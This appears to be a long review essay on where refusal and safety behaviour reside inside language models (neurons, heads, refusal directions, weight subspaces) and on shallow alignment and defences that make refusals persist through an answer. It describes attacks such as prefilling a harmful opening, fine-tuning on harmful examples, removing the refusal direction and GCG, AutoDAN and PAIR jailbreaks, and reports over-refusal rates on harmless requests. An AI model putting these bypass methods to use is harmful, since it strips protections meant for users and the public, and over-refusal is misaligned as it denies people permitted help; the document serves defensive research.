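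Attention is a good place to look because a request's harmfulness often depends on several words together, and the model uses attention to bring that information to the position where its answer begins. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites a study by Chao Huang and colleagues that found 50 attention heads mediate safety in Llama models. A Llama model with seven or eight billion weights has 1,024 heads, so 50 would be about 5%, close to the share of neurons Chen and colleagues reported.

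The similar percentages aren't evidence of a common mechanism. A head is a much larger component than a neuron, and the decision to refuse may involve both, with heads collecting the signs of harm and feed-forward neurons turning them into the words of a refusal. In that case, a search over heads and a search over neurons would each find a small group.

### Can single neurons be understood?

For years many researchers doubted that it made sense to study single neurons, because a neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. If that is right, safety neurons also help represent many other concepts, and freezing or removing them will have side effects that nobody can predict from a list of the neurons.

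Two groups challenged this view in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

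Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), applied this to safety. A feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's hidden state, so a researcher can steer the model by adding more of that vector. Shone and Dunlap report that steering with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

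*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) examines a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input raised the model's loss on ordinary text by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Cammarata, one of the researchers, goes further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that ordinary faults in an early image model caused much of the apparent muddle.

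This evidence makes neurons a more reasonable choice of unit than they seemed a few years ago, but it doesn't show that safety depends on only a few neurons. The 8% of activations that the Qwen model needed can come from different neurons for each input, so a model may use few neurons on any one request but a very large number across all harmful requests. And a neuron that steers a model towards refusing isn't necessarily one the model normally uses to refuse.

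### Directions across many neurons

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's hidden states largely carries refusal. Researchers usually compute such a direction r as a difference of averages, like the harmfulness direction described earlier. To remove it from a hidden state h, they use the same kind of projection that Sun and colleagues apply to gradients:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

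where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. According to the summary in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, by Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency, which no group of neurons described so far has done so cleanly.

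A direction and a set of neurons are not really rivals, because neurons write the direction. In Li and Kim's notation, neuron j adds b_j σ(a_j · x) to the hidden state, so the total push that a feed-forward part gives towards refusal is

Σ_j σ(a_j · x) (b_j · r̂)

Finding a refusal direction in a model's hidden state does not show how many neurons produce it. A total of 10 along that direction could come from ten neurons that contribute 1 each or from a thousand that contribute 0.01 each, and the direction would look the same in the hidden state.

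Safety may also depend on more than one direction. Ponkshe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that several directions govern safety and that models refuse less when prompts avoid the tokens that activate those directions. Wollschläger and colleagues, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, describe refusal as a cone containing several independent directions, with the usual difference of averages as its axis. Removing the axis may therefore leave the model other ways to refuse.

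Refusal directions seem fairly durable. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested whether refusal vectors taken from instruction-trained models still worked after several kinds of further training. In four model families, the old vectors still steered the models after every method except one, which itself worked by steering. But Nguyen and colleagues found that different kinds of safety training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and that the resulting directions also differed from one another. Both findings can be true if the directions still overlap enough. In Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma model, the directions from two training methods had a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the late layers, so a push of length 1 along one direction still moves the hidden state by 0.72 along the other, which may well be enough to change the answer.

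### The case against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether any set of directions belongs to safety alone. They worked mainly with changes in weights. For each weight matrix they took the difference between a chat model and its base model, split it into simple pieces, and kept the k output directions that account for most of the change, as the columns of a matrix U. The two operations

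UUᵀΔ and (I − UUᵀ)Δ

then keep only the part of a later fine-tuning update Δ that lies along those directions, or only the part that doesn't. They used five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with one to seven billion weights.

In their first test, they fine-tuned each chat model on maths problems, and separately on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along the alignment directions. If those directions were special to safety, they should matter more for the harmful update. The table shows two of the models, with a quarter of the directions kept. The harm score runs from 1 to 5:

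| Model | Score | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Top directions only | Random directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Maths | 13% | 36% | 21% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Harm | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | Maths | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harm | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The top directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that weight changes in the top directions have a large effect whatever the model is learning.

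That describes the smaller model well. In Llama 2, the result is less symmetrical than they suggest. The top directions preserved 36% of the rise in harm, while random ones preserved 10%. For the gain in maths, the figures were 40% and 30%. The 3-billion-weight Qwen model shows a difference in the same direction. The maths gains are small, so rounding affects the percentages, but the alignment directions in these models may have somewhat more to do with safety than with maths.

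The second test resembles a real defence. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths data mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together, and maths ability fell faster than when they removed random directions. This casts doubt on repairs such as SafeLoRA that rely on the difference between a chat model and its base.

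The third test measured how far the main directions of two updates coincide. If each update has ten main directions, and four are common to both while the rest are at right angles, the overlap is 0.4. The largest overlap was between the harmful update and the maths update, although one might expect it to be between the harmful and alignment updates, since training on harmful answers undoes alignment. The harmful and maths updates both started from the same finished chat model, which may explain part of their similarity.

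They also repeated the tests with base models they had trained only on safe answers, to isolate safety from the rest of alignment. In these models, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update. But the training had not made the models very safe. Llama 2's harm score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scores 1.74. Because the update taught so little safety, it is unlikely to reveal a safety subspace even if one exists.

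Finally, they compared hidden states for maths problems with those for two sets of harmful prompts, and found that the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths problems. They take this as evidence that safety isn't linearly separable. However, groups of hidden states can share the same main directions and still be separable. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, those for harmful requests could be (x, 1) and those for harmless ones (x, −1), with x anywhere between −10 and 10. Almost all the variation in both groups lies along the first number, so their main directions coincide, but the second number always separates the groups. Cao and colleagues' classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, which would be impossible if the hidden states had no such dimension.

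The same point limits how far these results contradict the studies of neurons. Wei and colleagues disabled most refusals by changing six ranks out of 4,096 in each matrix, after excluding directions that ordinary answers use. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the largest changes without excluding those directions. A small component that matters a great deal to refusals could easily lie outside the largest directions, or inside them without affecting the overlap much. Ponkshe and colleagues' results do show that a developer can't find safety just by subtracting one model from another and keeping the biggest differences.

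Working with weights may also be harder than working with hidden states. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined models that behave badly in general after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Blocking certain directions in the hidden states during fine-tuning reduced the general misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow task when the directions were blocked in the hidden states.

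### How the training method changes the location

Most of these studies examined the inside of one finished model, but Nguyen and colleagues varied the training. They trained each of three base models in three ways: by imitation of safe answers, by imitation of answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is harmful, and with ORPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

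They then ran 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests through each model, copying internal values from the harmless run into the harmful one. For every copy they computed

effect = (s_copied − s_harmful) / (s_harmless − s_harmful)

where s is the model's score for the likeliest refusing token minus its score for the likeliest compliant one. If s is 4 on the harmful request, −2 on the harmless one and 1 after copying, the effect is 0.5, so the copied part accounts for half of the difference. They did this first for whole layers, then for the attention heads and feed-forward parts of the five most influential layers:

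| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless requests refused | Where the effects were largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 47.8% | 59.6% | One attention head |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | One feed-forward part |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | Several feed-forward parts |
| Gemma-2-9B | Imitation | 44.2% | 36.0% | Spread evenly |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | Some feed-forward parts |
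| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | Spread evenly |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | 35.3% | 62.4% | Feed-forward parts |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | Feed-forward parts |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | Feed-forward parts |

The same base model can evidently end up with refusals that depend on quite different components. This is a problem for any general claim about which components safety depends on, including Li and Kim's 1.3% figure, which comes from a model that Meta trained using its own method.

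The strongest head in the Llama model trained by imitation had an effect of −0.33, which means it works against refusals, so removing it should make the model refuse more. The influential layers were all late ones, where a model carries out a decision, so the search could miss earlier parts that recognise harm. The ORPO models also learned from different data. They used 11,179 examples from BeaverTails, while the other two methods used 16,000 harmless examples and 4,000 from BeaverTails. This difference in data may explain some of ORPO's apparent effect.

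Nguyen and colleagues also describe a broader "alignment trilemma". They report that no method they studied provides all three properties they want: refusals that don't depend on a few components, safety that doesn't reduce the model's abilities, and behaviour that a developer can correct with small local edits.

The best evidence concerns the local edits. Steering a single attention head made little difference to safety in one Gemma model, increased over-refusal in another, and made Llama repeat itself. Steering whole layers worked better in some models. In the Gemma model trained with ORPO, it reduced over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a slight rise in successful attacks. In Llama, the same kind of steering ruined general ability. The MMLU score of the Llama model trained by imitation fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and then to zero as the steering grew stronger. The contrast may partly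 arise because hidden states differ in size between models, so steering of the same strength can be a much larger relative change in one model than in another.

The trilemma itself is less well supported. Nguyen and colleagues define the second condition as steering towards safety without losing ability, and the Gemma model trained with ORPO kept its MMLU score when steered. They still fail the model for over-refusal, which is a real fault but not a loss of ability. They fault the reasoning method partly for making answers longer and more expensive, which isn't one of the three conditions. Their results from nine models of similar size show that these methods fall short, but without an argument for why the three goals should conflict, the results don't rule out a method that meets all three.

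### Why the answers differ

"Safety depends on these parts" can mean that the parts are necessary or that they are sufficient, and much of the disagreement comes from treating these as a single claim. Suppose that either of two neurons can trigger a refusal by itself. Switching off one changes nothing, so neither appears necessary, although each is sufficient. If a refusal needs both neurons, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Li and Kim's removals test necessity, while Chen and colleagues' copying tests something closer to sufficiency, so the two methods can pick out different units without either being wrong.

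*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes a stricter test of necessity for models that process images as well as text. A classifier first selects about a thousand candidate neurons. The researchers then set each candidate to its average activation instead of zero, much as An and colleagues' correction does. A candidate counts only if its effect on refusals stands out from the effects of 300 control neurons. The researchers then repeat the search to find backup neurons that take over once the first ones stop working. Li and Kim don't describe a search for backups, so their list could omit units that have them.

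Refusal is also narrower than safety. A model that declines every AdvBench request may still give biased advice or help with a harmful plan split into innocent-looking requests. Li and Kim looked for units that matter for refusing blatant requests, a simple behaviour that is more likely to depend on a few units. Ponkshe and colleagues scored how harmful the answers were, and the researchers who blocked persona directions studied general misconduct. Their finding that safety is hard to isolate may hold for these broader behaviours even if a few units control the refusal of blatant requests.

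Li and Kim's classification is compatible both with safety being spread through the model and with it depending on a few components. Most of the computation behind a refusal may happen in the complex units, which are shared with other tasks and make up about 70% of Llama 2, while the final refusal may depend on a small group of other units. Damage to either group could end refusals, but damage to the complex units would usually ruin the model as well.

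On this evidence, calling neurons the "atomic functional unit" of safety is too strong. The important components changed with the training method in Nguyen and colleagues' models, and nothing suggests that refusals break down more naturally into neurons than into directions. Neurons are still practical to measure and freeze, which is all that Li and Kim's techniques require.

### Easier to protect and easier to damage

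Concentration has practical consequences whichever account is right. Suppose the two invented models, each with a total push of 10 towards refusal, refuse as long as the push stays above 5. In the model where ten neurons contribute 1 each, a developer can protect refusals by tracking those ten neurons, but an attacker who can edit the weights needs to delete only five. In the model where a thousand neurons contribute 0.01 each, the attacker has to delete 500, but the developer has to track all thousand, many of which probably have other functions that fine-tuning needs to change.

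Random damage usually affects the two models about equally. Deleting a random 1% of all neurons would most likely miss all ten in the first model and would remove about ten of the thousand in the second, leaving a push of 9.9. A model can therefore look robust to accidental changes and still be very fragile when someone knows which neurons to delete. Ponkshe and colleagues cite a study that found something similar in real models, where small random changes to the weights left safety intact, while fine-tuning moved the weights out of the safe region.

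In the most extreme case of fragility, a 2026 study by Kazemi and colleagues bypassed a model's safeguards through a single neuron, according to Nguyen and colleagues. This kind of attack requires access to the inside of a model, so it threatens models with downloadable weights far more than models that customers can reach only through a company's servers.

Protecting safety by freezing a few components has proved difficult. Wei and colleagues failed to do it with single weights, and Ponkshe and colleagues cite a study of multilingual models by Poppi and colleagues in which freezing the parameters that affected safety did not reliably preserve it during fine-tuning. An attacker has to break only one necessary part, whereas a defender has to preserve that part, its inputs and everything that later acts on its output. Methods such as *NeuronGuard* spread safety over more neurons, which removes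 the obvious place to attack but makes safety harder to freeze.

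## Making the safety decision last through the whole response

Freezing can at best preserve the refusals a chat model already has, and those refusals are weak in a way that has nothing to do with fine-tuning. The model mostly settles whether to refuse in the first few words of its answer. If the answer starts out as help, the model seldom turns back. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 study of how fine-tuning weakens refusals.)

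### How far into an answer safety training reaches

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of such an opening alone, Qi and colleagues added one to the start of answers from base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without this opening, and to 2.1% when its answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows such an apology, so safety training could get most of its measured effect by making a few opening words more likely.

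To check whether this happens in practice, they compared chat models with their base models token by token. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to all 330 requests, and for each position k in an answer y to a request x they computed

KL( chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ base(· | x, y_<k) )

the same measure of disagreement that Fu and colleagues use in their training. The two models differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, found something similar in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. From the second to the eighth token of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model found the text about as predictable as its base model did, and sometimes more so.

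Some of this decline is unrelated to safety. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues counted the tokens that a base model rates as more likely than a chat model does, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). On harmful requests the count fell from about 45 early in the answer to 35 later, but it also fell on harmless ones, from 30 to 25. They compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change in version.

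The behavioural evidence is stronger. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can control its opening words like this.

They argue that nothing in ordinary safety training discourages this. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers to such requests nearly always open with a refusal, so it is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after a different opening. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful answer's first token has a probability of 50% and the rest follows with a probability of 90%, so the whole answer has a probability of 45%. If training cuts the first probability to 0.01% and leaves the second unchanged,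 the whole answer becomes extremely unlikely, but a user who supplies the first token still gets the rest 90% of the time.

Shallow alignment also helps explain why a little fine-tuning can do so much damage. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens had the largest gradients and changed most.

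### Training a model to recover

The obvious remedy is to show the model what to do after a bad opening. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained the model to minimise

−log p(r | x, h_≤k)

where h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise they drew k at random from 1 to 100, so that the text breaks off in the middle of a harmful answer and a refusal follows. They mixed in harmless Alpaca instructions with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour the same. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

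| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training worked best against the attack it resembles. Optimised suffixes still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. The model also stayed safer when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

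Bach and colleagues repeated the recovery training as a baseline for their own method, and it cut the success rate of harmful openings from 23.0% to 0.8%. Their method cut it to 0.5%, which is hardly a meaningful improvement. They attribute shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens at later positions in an answer. I find missing examples a more convincing explanation. Recovery training uses the standard loss and still changes the model's behaviour up to 100 tokens in, so the signal there seems strong enough when the data contain relevant examples.

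### Protecting the first words during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning does its damage in the opening words, a developer could protect those words instead of particular units. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with

−Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ( β_t log [ p(y_t) / p_chat(y_t) ] )

where p(y_t) is the probability that the model in training gives to the target token at position t, p_chat(y_t) is the probability from the original chat model, and σ is the logistic function. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies each token's gradient by

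w_t = 2σ( −β_t log [ p(y_t) / p_chat(y_t) ] )

At the start of training, the two probabilities are equal, so w_t is 1 and has no effect. As training makes a token more likely than it originally was, w_t shrinks, and it shrinks faster when β_t is large. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has raised the probability of the third token from 0.1% to 10%, w_t is about 0.0002, and training barely raises the probability further. For the same increase at the fiftieth token, w_t is 0.77, and training continues almost as usual.

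The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat are averages over three runs:

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success: ordinary loss | Attack success: new loss | Task score: ordinary loss | Task score: new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Examples of a fully obedient assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
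| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This is a harder test than the ones Li and Kim used for freezing, since it includes data meant to undo refusals, and the method doesn't require anyone to find safety-critical units. It reduced Llama's gain from fine-tuning on maths problems from 16.2 points to 11.9, but didn't reduce Gemma's. Like freezing, the method only preserves the safety a model already has. It protects the opening of the answer and doesn't help when someone else has written that opening.

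### Freezing under jailbreak tests

Li and Kim checked how their frozen models cope with jailbreaks, using 120 requests from HarmBench and three standard attacks. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model comply, AutoDAN optimises whole prompts, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. The percentages are all multiples of 1/1,200, which suggests that they averaged ten runs. "Smaller" and "larger" are the same two freezing settings as before, with about 7% and 72% of Llama 2's units frozen:

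| Fine-tuning data | Attack | Before fine-tuning | No freezing | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GCG | 33.33% | 53.08% | 40.25% | 37.75% |
| Alpaca | AutoDAN | 1.08% | 7.41% | 2.33% | 1.66% |
| Alpaca | PAIR | 12.25% | 22.25% | 14.5% | 14.08% |
| Dolly | GCG | 33.33% | 62.91% | 43.25% | 40.66% |
| Dolly | AutoDAN | 1.08% | 16.16% | 9.66% | 8.33% |
| Dolly | PAIR | 12.25% | 25.25% | 15.25% | 14.75% |

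(The column for fine-tuning without freezing is headed "GSM8K" in the paper, but the captions name Alpaca and Dolly, so the heading is probably a leftover.)

With Alpaca, the smaller freezing setting prevented about two thirds of the rise in GCG's success rate and more than three quarters of the rise in PAIR's, a larger share than it prevented for direct HEx-PHI requests. But GCG already succeeded a third of the time before fine-tuning, and freezing can't bring the rate below that because it only limits the harm that fine-tuning adds.

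### Choosing again at every step

Li and Kim acknowledge this. At the end of the ICLR paper, they extend their hypothesis to say that safety training should also get a model to reconsider, at each token, whether to keep answering or refuse. The extended version describes a goal, since they say current models don't do this. Their probing experiment followed answers for only the first ten tokens, so it couldn't have shown whether the choice lasts through the whole response.

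They had already built a method with this goal. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that ordinary training leaves a model to work out for itself which requests are harmful while it also learns tone, style and phrasing, and that these other goals dilute the safety signal. So they give the model an explicit classification task. They add one special token at the start of the input, and a small output layer turns that token's hidden state into a verdict, benign or malicious. The training loss becomes

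L = L_answers + λ · L_class

where L_class penalises wrong verdicts and λ is small (0.1 or 0.01), so that classification doesn't crowd out everything else. The fine-tuning data were 29,600 requests, half harmful and half harmless. For the Llama 2 base model they also added the task to a round of further pretraining on Wikipedia, with labels from Llama Guard.

The verdict affects the answer in two ways. First, the answer's tokens can attend to the special token and so draw on its information about harm. Second, if the classifier judges the request malicious, the software inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and lets the model continue from there. If the request looks benign, the classifier keeps checking the ten most recent tokens, and a few malicious verdicts in a row trigger the same insertion mid-answer. The insertion takes advantage of shallow alignment, since a model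 that has just written an apology will usually continue refusing.

Checking after every token would take a lot of computation. Li and Kim found that checking often at first and then less and less kept safety about the same, while adding under 0.2 extra tokens per generated token. However, that schedule eventually stops checking altogether, so it works if harm shows up early but could miss harmful text late in a long answer.

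These are the attack success rates for versions of Llama-2-7B:

| Test | Same training without the classifier | With DPO added | Meta's chat model | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, direct requests | 1.15% | 1.5% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| AdvBench, compliant opening | 92.7% | 12.12% | 39.62% | 0.4% |
| HEx-PHI, compliant opening | 92.73% | 21.52% | 60.91% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench, optimised suffix | 41% | 14% | 28% | 0% |
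| AdvBench, request nested in stories | 38% | 0% | 36% | 2% |

The first two rows show shallow alignment clearly. A model that refuses almost every direct request complies with over 90% of them when its response starts with a few agreeable words, and the classifier nearly eliminates the problem. The classifier's advantage over recovery training is smaller. When the response started with 40 tokens of harmful text, the classifier model's rate was 2.1%, compared with 4.5% for recovery training in Qi and colleagues' paper, though the two groups judged harm differently.

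When Li and Kim left the special token out of the input, the model's safety returned to the level of ordinary training, with a rate of 1.15% on direct AdvBench requests. Most of the added protection seems to come from the classifier running alongside the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. I also don't think the suffix result is decisive, because an attacker who knew about the classifier would try to fool it too, and the reported tests don't include such an attack.

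### Does the model still know that it is writing something harmful?

Li and Kim had to train a new classifier, but the model's hidden states may already contain the information needed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through an answer. The hidden states at these tokens carry a strong safety signal, which grows as a harmful answer gets longer, and inserting the tokens can make the model stop and refuse. Zhao and colleagues had found that the hidden state at the end of such formatting reflects whether the model will answer or refuse, so it makes sense that repeating the formatting makes the model redo that decision.

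Zhang and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result, with hidden states for harmful and harmless text becoming harder to tell apart as the answer went on. The two results may be compatible, because one concerns inserted formatting tokens and the other concerns the text of the answer. A model could have information available about whether the text is harmful but fail to use it while writing the next sentence.

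Their remedy is to train the hidden states themselves so that harmful and harmless text stay separate even after several harmful tokens. For each harmful request, a model writes a harmless version in nearly the same words and answers that. This answer, rather than a refusal, becomes the training target. They reason that a model with one standard refusal is easy to break, since removing a single refusal direction from its hidden states can be enough. They report low or near-zero success for six attacks on two models.

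*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures the depth of safety training more directly, by how much it lowers the log-probability of each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages. If these are natural logarithms, the typical token became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training. Even the baseline had a substantial effect well past the opening, so not all safety training is "only a few tokens deep".

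### Reasoning about safety

A model can also think about safety before it answers. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) describes deliberative alignment, a 2024 method in which the model reasons over a written safety policy. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to reason about each request from several perspectives, and report that it resists unfamiliar kinds of attack much better. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to encourage this reasoning, so it doesn't need many worked examples.

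Reasoning before answering gives a model more text in which to detect a problem, but also more in which to shift away from refusing. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracks how strongly the hidden states of reasoning models point towards refusal. On harmful requests, a drop in this signal at the start of reasoning was associated with unsafe behaviour. One of the models showed the same drop on harmless requests, so the drop alone isn't a reliable warning sign.

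The opposite failure is a safe answer after unsafe reasoning. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) proposes a reward against it,

R = 1 − |p_z − p_y|

where p_z is a safety score computed from the final hidden state and p_y is a safety score for the written answer. If the answer scores 1 and the hidden state only 0.3, the reward is 0.3. But a model that scores 0 on both gets the full reward, so this term can only enforce consistency, and something else has to reward safety. It also relies on the hidden-state score being right.

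### What deeper alignment costs

For ordinary chat models, the measured alignment tax of these methods is small. Recovery training lowered Llama 2's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Bach and colleagues tried penalising, at each step, the tokens that the base model prefers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2%, while the MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 66.8% and the score on a trivia test rose slightly. The largest loss was 4.7 points on ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements. The method requires running the base and chat models at the same time, so they then developed a version that changes the weights.

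The figures for Li and Kim's classifier are harder to interpret. They report that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 7.38 on MT-Bench with their method and 7.56 without it, 41.77% and 41.09% on GSM8K, and 58.20% and 59.1% on MMLU. But the GSM8K and MMLU scores are identical to those in an appendix test that left out the special token. These scores probably show that the extra training did little damage, but they probably don't measure how the model performs when the classifier is on and can interrupt an answer. Li and Kim did not evaluate the helpfulness of their Llama 2 version because they considered its training too limited.

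The most likely drawback of constant checking is over-refusal, which these scores don't measure. In Li and Kim's tests on requests nested in stories, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the method acted on a single malicious verdict, 6% when it waited for three in a row, and 14% when it waited for five. They warn that the quicker settings will also interrupt more harmless answers, but don't report how often. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to reduce over-refusal, because a model that can still change course later has less reason to refuse a doubtful request at once, and they report that it does.

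Safety training can reduce accuracy much more in reasoning models, although in Huang and colleagues' tests, training on long safety reasoning reduced it far less than training on short stock refusals.
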